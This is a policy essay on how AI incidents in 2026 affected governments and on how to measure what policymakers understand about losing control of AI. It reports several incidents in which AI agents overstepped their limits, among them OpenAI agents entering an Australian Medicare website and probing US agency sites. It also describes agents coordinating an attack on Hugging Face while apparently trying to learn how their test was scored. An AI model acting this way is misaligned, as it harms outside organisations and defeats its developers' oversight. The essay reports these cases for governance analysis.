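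The industry does not always ask for the same thing. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI's capabilities could be catastrophic, and an OpenAI safety researcher publicly supported the Sanders bill, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. ControlAI opens its briefings with such warnings, but Miotti rejected the two companies' call to slow down as inadequate. Lawmakers who trust the executives' warning may well prefer their proposal to slow down too.

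## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed in governments

According to the warning-shot hypothesis, officials who set aside predictions about AI will act once they can see the harm from an accident. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that reveals a larger danger, as a small factory fire can reveal that none of the sprinklers work.

Governments have often behaved this way. Policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected better preparation for catastrophes only after one had happened. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, predicts that mistakes with military AI will keep killing people until a catastrophic one makes everybody reconsider. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.)

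Officials can draw the wrong lesson even from a visible incident. They may blame a person, such as an engineer who gave an AI agent too much access, and ask companies for stricter procedures. They may treat the incident as ordinary hacking and order departments to repair their websites. Or they may worry for a month and forget it when the next emergency arrives. Stricter procedures and repaired websites are useful, but an official could order them without learning that developers cannot yet guarantee what their systems do.

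How much an incident should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that developers are nowhere near being able to control their systems. She thinks a break-in by an AI agent within a year is 90% likely if that is true, and 45% likely if developers merely need better procedures. After a break-in, she should raise her 20% to 33%. A colleague who thought a break-in equally likely in both cases has no reason to change his mind. These numbers are invented, but they show how two officials can understand an incident equally well and still respond differently.

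### Three months to reach the prime minister's office

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

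The direct harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

Much of the anger in Canberra was about the delay. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. They told nobody in Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days later, when they emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff read the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived and 92 days after the breach.

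Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice that OpenAI's AI had broken into a government website, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A minister can therefore meet the head of an AI company without learning of a break-in that its AI has already carried out against his government.

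Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. This is a problem for the warning-shot hypothesis, because an incident can serve as a warning only if the government hears about it.

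The case is misalignment in the plainest sense, because the agent pursued an innocent research task in a way its developer did not want. Nobody had asked it to enter a closed part of a government website. The case can also fairly be read as human error, since the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, and somebody at OpenAI chose to run it on the open internet.

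### American agents on American government websites

OpenAI's agents also misbehaved on websites run by the company's own government. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed several cases from the summer, which the Los Angeles Times describes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and then posted it elsewhere online without being told to. At the Department of Education, agents obtained access keys meant for developers, though they gathered only public data. OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

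Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* adds that Transluce saw other uncontrolled activity at the Justice and Commerce departments and on the websites of five states, including California and Texas. Some of it could not be traced to OpenAI with certainty. The Commerce Department houses the government's own testers of advanced AI.

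These cases bear most directly on the backfire argument, because an American company's AI acted against its developer's wishes on the American state's own websites. They did almost no damage. The SEC said no non-public information had been accessed, and the Education Department found no impact on its website or databases. Both agencies addressed whether anybody got in, as a security officer would after an attempted break-in. In the comments that the Los Angeles Times quotes, neither agency discussed why the agents had gone beyond their instructions.

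The incidents also qualify the claim that a state developing advanced AI is exposed first because it is closest to the technology. An agent on the open internet can reach public websites in any country equally easily. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents, and at least five of the affected websites belonged to Australian governments. Closeness probably matters more for AI that runs inside a country's ministries, banks and armed forces, but none of these incidents began there.

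The number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. Around the start of October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, in a review that goes back to November 2025. A company that searched less would report fewer incidents and look safer, so governments cannot yet compare one developer with another, or one year with the next, by counting what companies disclose.

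### The break-in at Hugging Face, and tests in Britain

Altman judged the attack on Hugging Face to be the most serious of these events. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. On 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, one of the two outside organisations that investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. That modest aim still led them to hack another company, which gives officials reason to doubt that AI needs hostile intentions to be dangerous.

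The victim was an American company, not the American state, so the attack is better evidence of a failure of control than of harm to a government. It also led to the discovery of the other cases. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Without that larger attack, Australia might still not know about the smaller one.

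Britain learned about misbehaving agents from its own staff. The AI Security Institute ran models on the live internet in July, and that summer it reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's cyber tests. A government that runs such tests does not have to wait for a company to tell it about misbehaviour, although the tests may create some of the danger they are meant to measure. The Budget later included money for a unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents".

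| Incident | Damage reported | How it came to light | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on US government websites, summer | None, according to the SEC and the Education Department | OpenAI warned the agencies and disclosed the cases on 25 September | Harm to the state whose company built the AI |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare statistics website, June | Non-public data taken, with no sign that the agent reached patients' records | OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September | Harm to a state that did not build the AI |
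| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | A break-in at an American company | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July | Loss of control inside the developing country, but outside its government |

### Australia's turn towards regulation

Australian officials first treated the Medicare breach as a website problem. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", so it went to people who find and repair such weaknesses. Services Australia spent several days confirming the vulnerability. The country's AI Safety Institute, whose staff were perhaps the most likely to ask why an agent had behaved that way, also waited nine days to hear about it.

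The description changed on 24 September, when the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) announced a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* attribute the cyber incident to an OpenAI model's "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". However, the department asked the reviewers about reporting, responsibilities within government, companies' duties, penalties and the defences of official networks. It did not ask whether developers would be able to control stronger models.

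In its first practical order, the government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported five days later. The advice was sensible but not new. In May, before any of these incidents, an Australian government advisory had urged public bodies to replace or isolate old systems because AI was speeding up attacks. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* notes that the advisory treated advanced AI as making existing weaknesses worse, rather than as a new kind of risk.

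At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP in the chair, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon called it accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and said OpenAI would welcome a duty to report such incidents. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That advice may be good, since criminals use agents too, but it shifts part of the job of containing an AI system from its developer to every organisation whose website the system might visit.

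On 10 November the government released and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced a regulator for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The companies would have to allow independent checks of their models, keep security controls throughout development and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Those that did not would face significant penalties.

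The recommendation most relevant to the backfire argument asks the government to consider mandatory reports on matters "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A company might then have to report that a model had worked against its developer's intentions, even if the model had hacked nobody. Governments would get steadier evidence about whether developers control their systems, and would depend less on a company choosing to send an email.

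Another recommendation is a possible new crime that a company would commit if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The proposal suits a technology that can do damage no person intended. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He was drawing a comparison with a careless gun owner, which works less well for a technology that nobody can make fully safe. A model could still cause a disaster after its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, and the developer would have committed no crime.

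None of this is law yet. The review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. HeadTopics reported that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

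Ministers switched between three ways of describing the problem. The announced duties concern AI that its developers may not control. Burke also discussed how quickly attackers exploit weaknesses, and wanted the government to use AI to find them first. An AI incident can therefore lead a minister to want more AI, which is reasonable if the aim is to repair websites. Marles called for independent assessment of models, but told Australians to have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the agencies that oversee the country's cyber security. That reassurance is hard to square with Kwon's admission that they might have missed the breach.

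Albanese also presented regulation as a way to get the benefits of AI. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes him: "You can’t turn it off and pretend it isn’t happening." OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre outside Sydney, and Australia hopes to attract more. Albanese had argued much the same in a July speech, before he knew of the breach. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised that speech for offering no answers to even the most urgent problems. After the breach he offered some answers on how to supervise AI companies, but he still held that Australia could not stop the technology.

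Australia is the best evidence from 2026 for the warning-shot hypothesis. The government promised a regulator less than seven weeks after the review began, although the incident had harmed no patient. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the government was already writing national AI standards and had announced earlier in the year that it would set up an office to coordinate AI policy. In an August poll, taken before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% saw it as an opportunity. The breach probably made the rules stricter and brought them in sooner. It also suited a government that wanted to act, because the company responsible was rich and foreign and had embarrassed the government.

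The weak point is finding staff for the independent assessments, which Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the assessors would come from and how anyone would know they were capable of the work. The government has also withheld the full review, for what Albanese said were national security reasons. Outsiders can read the recommendations but can't tell whether the reviewers thought the next incident might be much worse.

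### Washington's voluntary answer

The United States had more reason than Australia to worry about its own AI, but its government took fewer binding measures. The first response in Congress came in September, when Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. In that attack, agents acted against their developer's wishes, but an inquiry into one company can easily end by finding that the company was careless.

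On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The investigation was probably not a response to the Hugging Face attack, since Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The incident may still have given the investigators more to ask about.

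OpenAI reacted most drastically to the agents on government websites, pausing the training of its latest models hours after disclosing the cases. It said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as the technology developed. Trump took the opposite position that weekend, telling reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and arguing that people wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead of China. He responded by talking about a rival country, although it had been widely reported that American agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites.

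On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Because these measures concern what American companies do with their own systems, the accord is closer to the backfire argument than anything Trump said that week. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could stop cooperating with the auditor without breaking the law.

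An agreement with six companies was probably in preparation before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incidents may not have prompted it, even though Trump signed only four days after the disclosure. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also been calling for a slower pace earlier in September. The incidents may have made it easier for the companies to sign and harder for the White House to do nothing.

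American officials responded to that autumn's Nvidia scandal with binding trade measures, but after American AI probed their own websites, the main result was a promise from the companies.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An intelligence chief has access to secrets and to the president, which could help if an AI system caused a national emergency. But intelligence agencies exist mainly to watch foreign governments and other adversaries. Whether the new body treats American AI as a possible source of danger will depend on whom Clayton hires and what Trump asks him to look for.

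Trump softened his language a little in November. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", VOA reported. He also repeated that he opposed anything that would control or stifle it.

Some members of Congress went much further. When Senator Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence in September, his office cited escaped AI systems. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. She was responding to an essay about humanity losing control by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rather than to a new incident. This warning from inside the industry seems to have influenced her at least as much as the break-ins.

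### A hotline for AI incidents

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". Beijing described the same arrangements but wrote "AI" throughout. In the agreement, both governments treat some of the danger as shared, which they would have little reason to do if they saw AI only as a contest.

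Neither government has publicly defined an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a hack that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call. The definition matters for the backfire argument. If officials define an incident as an attack by a person using AI, the channel will deal with misuse. If they also include attacks that an AI agent carries out without orders, each government would sometimes have to tell its main rival that one of its own companies had lost control of an AI system.

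Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an American AI agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. The Medicare case makes his example easy to imagine, because that agent entered a foreign government's website while doing an ordinary research task. Australia, an American ally, believed that the breach was an accident, but China might not believe the same about a breach of its own systems.

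In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. But before the November summit, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He still described the relationship as competition, but both measures respond to doubts about whether people can control AI, and the two governments would have little to discuss if both took that control for granted.

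The summit's results were modest. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. It is unclear whether officials held the promised dialogue by the November deadline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely anytime soon. He also suggested that Trump was more willing to allow talks because he was confident in America's lead over China. If he is right, competition as well as the incidents helped bring about the talks, and they could end if the lead appeared to shrink.

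Another, more practical weakness of the channel is that governments can use it to share only what they know. In the Medicare case, the Australian government knew nothing about the intrusion for almost three months, and no one has shown that the US government knew sooner. If the website had been Chinese, Chinese officials might have discovered the intrusion first and called to ask about it, and the American official who answered would have had nothing to tell them.

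## How to measure what policymakers understand

The incidents of 2026 changed what some governments announced, but announcements are weak evidence of what policymakers understand. The most detailed survey on the subject, of American security specialists, closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Researchers could repeat it to see how the specialists' beliefs have changed since then.

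### The survey of 111 security specialists

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues carried out the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and reported the results in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, helped with the survey, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded it.

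The team sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. From 30 April, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. IST offered each participant $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. The survey had more than 70 questions, including optional sections for specialists in cyber security, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

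Of the 111 respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and their median length of service was ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams, one of the researchers, as saying that the Forecasting Research Institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach. But 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so a general who had never dealt with AI might answer quite differently.

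### What the headline figures mean

IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misstates the survey's most striking figure. The researchers asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. The press release says that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate outside human control, which is a different claim, because someone who gives an event a one-in-three chance does not expect it.

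The press release also describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a phrase missing from the full report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were arguably outside human control for only a few days, so they would fit the report's description but not the press release's. The report's appendices do not include the questionnaire, so it is unclear what the respondents thought they were estimating.

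According to Mauro's account, speakers at the launch event made two more errors. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, told the audience that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which a median of 33% does not support. A panellist said that 70% of the biological and chemical specialists thought AI already made bioweapons meaningfully more likely. The real figure was 33%, and another 37% expected it within two or three years. A minister who hears the numbers third-hand will probably do no better than these specialists.

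The researchers also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Forty percent of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, according to the press release, and 26% put it at 10% or more, according to the full report. Most respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

Respondents then said how likely such a catastrophe would have to be before pursuing American leadership in AI became unacceptable. About 35% set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name one. IST borrowed the idea from Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic test.

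IST reports that 61% put the danger at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. Of those 34, 9 put the danger in the same range as their limit and 25 put it above. IST writes in a heading that "most experts" put it above, but those 25 are only 45% of the 56.

These answers also provide little evidence of what respondents want the government to do. On the balance between speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. The report's foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, but in a group of 111, the difference between those favouring safety and those favouring speed is about three people.

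### Which answers concern the backfire argument

Respondents worried most about misuse by adversaries, for example with biological or cyber weapons, which 72% ranked among the top three threats from AI to national security. Only 39% ranked people gradually ceding control to AI systems that high. But many respondents who ranked misuse first must also have given AI a substantial chance of escaping human control.

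| Answer | Who answered | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 72% ranked adversarial misuse among the top three threats | Whole survey | Misuse |
| 52% thought AI would help attackers more than defenders with biological and chemical weapons | 25 people, mostly specialists in those fields | Misuse |
| The median chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33% | Whole survey | Backfire argument |
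| 39% ranked people gradually ceding control to AI among the top three threats | Whole survey | Backfire argument, through dependence on AI |
| 28% were somewhat confident, and nobody highly confident, that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace | 42 people, mostly cyber security specialists | Backfire argument |
| 50% thought the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits | 42 people, mostly defence and weapons specialists | Mainly the backfire argument |
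| 40% gave at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Whole survey | Either |

The nuclear answers are the least obvious entry in the table. In their written comments, these respondents mostly feared an accident, such as their country launching a missile because its own AI gave a false warning. Such an accident could happen without superintelligence or an enemy, but it could still count as a state coming to harm because it relied on AI that did not do what its developers intended.

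The catastrophe question doesn't distinguish between causes. One respondent may have imagined a terrorist with an engineered virus, and another an AI system that nobody could switch off. Both count towards the 40% and could count towards the 61%, so neither figure measures support for the backfire argument.

Respondents largely accepted that AI may soon become much more capable. About 80% expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2035. Their doubts about regaining control suggest that many would also accept that developers cannot guarantee what AI does. But the published results don't show whether respondents thought a failure could first harm the state that built the AI, or whether they thought being ahead of China would remove the danger. An official who expects only China to lose control of its AI could have given the same 33% as one who worries about an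 American system.

All these questions asked for opinions, which people can give without being able to explain them. Some respondents also seem to have found the format difficult. Seventeen gave forecasts in an impossible order, for example by naming a later year for a 10% chance of an event than for a 50% chance. Their estimates of the chance of losing control may be equally rough.

### Why the margin of error is too generous

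A margin of error shows how far a survey's result could differ from the truth by chance alone, if the researchers had picked people at random. For a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people. This is about 9 percentage points either way for 111 people, 15 for the 42 in the cyber section, and 20 for the 25 in the chemical and biological section. For the 61% result, which is based on 56 people, the range is about 48% to 73%, so even with random selection it would not be certain that a majority put the danger at or above their limit.

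Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not pick people at random, so the true uncertainty is larger. They started with people they knew, and only 111 of the 350 invitations led to a completed survey. Someone who dismisses concerns about losing control of AI has little reason to spend 50 minutes on the survey. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue.

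Suppose that only 20% of the 239 who did not take part would have given a catastrophe at least a 5% chance. The share among all 350 would then be about 26% instead of 40%, which is outside the 31–49% margin of error. The share would be 13% if none of the 239 would have said so, and 81% if all of them would have. A larger survey that recruited people the same way would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

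The order of the options may also have affected the answers, because every respondent saw the same order and people tend to favour options near the top. This is a particular problem for the threat ranking, which produced the 72% figure.

Cybersecurity Dive called the survey a high-quality snapshot of the expectations behind AI policy conversations. That seems fair as a description of people who already take part in those conversations. The survey is also limited as a baseline, because if IST surveyed another 111 people after the incidents, the 40% would have to rise to about 53% before the change was clearly more than chance. Surveying the same people again would detect a smaller change.

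### Other surveys of officials

Other recent surveys had larger or more representative samples of officials, but covered different topics. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), an Axios article, reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the Penta Group, a consultancy. Among respondents, 27% let AI inform their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Daily AI use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%).

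Policymakers' use of AI is a poor measure of how well they understand it. A legislator whose chatbot drafts good speeches may come to trust AI too much, or may notice how often it ignores instructions. The survey has almost 20 times as many respondents as IST's, but it cannot show which of these outcomes is more common.

The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. These aides draft the laws, so their preference matters, but it could come from their views about states' rights rather than about AI.

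In Britain, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of more than 100 MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. This finding has little to do with loss of control, but the survey shows that researchers can get answers from a reasonable cross-section of a national parliament. They could ask a similar sample more relevant questions.

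*How New Issues Become Polarized* examines how AI becomes a partisan issue, using a survey of 129 legislators from 44 American states and case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Partisanship could also affect measurements of understanding, since legislators may start to answer questions about AI out of party loyalty once their parties have taken sides.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, so it could compare attitudes before and after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers could repeat the other surveys in the same way. The 2022 and 2023 answers are too old to describe what officials think now.

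### Asking without naming the danger

A survey question that mentions loss of control may plant the idea. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has avoided this in its surveys of the American public by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count.

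The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. About 300 adults took each survey, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. If the samples were random, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% could not easily be. The respondents are volunteers, as IST's are, so the trend is more informative than the 24% figure. The organisation makes the same point and calls its method rough.

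It also asked people for the probability of extinction from AI. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk. Security specialists know far more about AI than the public does, but some of IST's respondents may also have given a percentage because the survey asked for one.

An open question also misclassifies some people, as readers pointed out when the organisation published its results. A person who has heard the case for worrying about AI counts as unaware if they still think nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely. Someone else may name AI after watching a film about killer robots, and so count as aware, with no idea why researchers are worried.

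A more useful open question for officials would be, "What are the three most likely ways that AI could seriously harm this country in the next ten years?" Researchers could count the answers that involve enemies, those that involve accidents with the country's own systems, and those that involve neither. Answers to IST's open questions hint at what they might find. When asked what the security community fails to understand about AI, respondents most often mentioned the speed of progress. Fewer raised misalignment or loss of control in their written comments, although nearly all gave loss of control at least a 10% chance when asked directly.

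### What officials say in public

Researchers can also study officials without asking them anything. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. To trace the influence of industry, the researcher listed who had testified, sorted the testimony into themes, and wrote notes on the assumptions about AI that the speakers seemed to share. Researchers could use the same method to count how often senators describe a danger from an American company's AI and how often they describe one from China.

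Hearings show what senators are willing to say on the record, often in words their staff wrote. A study limited to hearings would also miss less formal meetings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable where members discussed their fears about AI with company executives and academics.

A written answer can be even harder to interpret. In February 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for losing control of AI. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that many experts take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. A researcher would record that the government had mentioned loss of control, but the reply shows little about what Narayan himself thinks, because it describes experts' views and civil servants usually draft such answers.

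Some campaigners collect striking quotations instead. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, another companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists about a dozen statements by American politicians. One politician warned that the race to be first in AI may be "the race to be the first to lose control". Another asked what would happen if any country lost control of its AI, "including our own". Both come close to stating the backfire argument, so at least a few politicians can put it into words. The page cannot show how many, because nobody counted the politicians who said the opposite or said nothing.

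Counting words avoids this kind of selection but loses context. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the think tank CeSIA counted words in the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations consultation. "Cyber" appeared in 34% of them, "superintelligence" in about 1% and "takeover" in a single submission. Most of the submissions came from outside government. Some writers may also have left out their worst fears, so a low count can reflect caution as well as ignorance.

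### From awareness to championing

The same essay proposes a ladder for placing individual policymakers:

- **Level 0:** aware that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** convinced that AI threatens humanity's existence.
- **Level 2:** actively working to reduce the danger.
- **Level 3:** a champion who keeps working on it despite a political cost, or alone.

By the essay's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. It places them at Level 0 or 1 based on those remarks, and counts roughly three members at Level 3. It also says the number grew from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubled about every five and a half months. These figures are inconsistent. If a handful means five, doubling at that rate for the whole period would give more than 700 members, but Congress has only 535. Growth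 from five to 40 implies a doubling about every 14 months, though it may have been faster recently.

The ladder helps a campaigner decide what to say at the next meeting. Someone who has never heard of the problem needs an introduction, while someone already convinced may need a draft amendment. But the ladder has a serious flaw as a measure of understanding, because it treats comprehension, agreement and action as stages of one process. A minister who can explain the argument perfectly and rejects it for good reasons would be placed at Level 0, alongside a colleague who has only seen a headline.

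People can also act without passing through the lower levels of the ladder. lgonza reports that 11 British MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. Some had signed ControlAI's statement about extinction, but others may have been concerned only about misuse. Level 1 also requires belief in a threat to all of humanity, so an official who expects AI to disable the national payments system, and wants to prevent that, has no obvious place on the ladder.

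A better method would be to score each official separately on comprehension, agreement and action. Signatures, such as those ControlAI collected from about one in three of the first politicians it briefed, would count only towards agreement. A minister who understands but disagrees would score high on comprehension and low on agreement.

### Budgets and votes

Money and votes are harder to fake than words because a government has to give something up for them, but they usually have several motives. In July 2025, according to StateScoop, the US Senate voted to remove a proposed ban on states enforcing their own AI laws from a budget bill. In one statement in the collection on the book's companion page, apparently about the same proposal, a politician objects both to "the rise of the machines" and to taking away states' rights, and even that politician might not know which reason mattered more.

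A budget also doesn't show why policymakers approved it. Britain's extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute could reflect fear of criminals, fear of uncontrolled AI or a wish to impress investors. Researchers would learn more from what the money is spent on. For example, spending on tests of whether models obey their developers is better evidence of concern about misalignment than the institute's total budget.

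Budgets and votes are also late measures of understanding, and most officials control neither. A ministry adviser may understand the argument for years before anyone asks for a decision that depends on it. Legislators may support a bill because their party told them to, and a bill may fail even though its sponsors understood it well.

### A better study

A randomised study could test whether explaining the argument to officials improves their understanding, which none of these methods does. Researchers would recruit officials, give them all the same survey, and then randomly choose who receives a briefing now and who receives it later. They would survey both groups again shortly after the first briefings to measure the immediate effect, and a third time after six months to measure what lasted. The later group would receive its briefing only after the third survey, so that it could serve as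 a comparison until then.

The surveys would have to ask about comprehension, agreement and action separately.

| What to measure | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "Why do some people think a country could be harmed by its own AI, even if it is ahead of its rivals? Which step would a critic attack?" | Two markers, one who accepts the argument and one who rejects it, score the answers without knowing who had a briefing |
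| Agreement | "How likely is your own country to lose control of an AI system within ten years, with no way to regain control?" | The official's own estimate |
| Action | "How high would that chance have to be before you supported delaying a new model?" | The answer, together with the official's votes, questions and spending decisions over the next six months |

The comprehension questions cover what other people think and why, so that a sceptic can still get full marks. Officials could also be asked what might have caused a real incident, such as the Medicare breach. An official who understands how developers train AI will at least consider the possibility that nobody told the agent to do it.

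The number of officials needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 33% of officials can explain the argument without a briefing (this figure is unrelated to IST's median of 33%). The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share who can explain it after a briefing | People needed in each group |
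|---|---|
| 43% | 369 |
| 50% | 131 |
| 60% | 53 |

Detecting a rise from 33% to 50% therefore requires 262 officials in total. If IST's 111 respondents had been split into two groups, the study would have had only about a 44% chance of detecting that rise. Some officials will drop out or change jobs within six months, and if a quarter do, the researchers need to recruit about 350. IST received roughly one completed survey for every three invitations, so at that rate the researchers would need to invite about 1,100 people.

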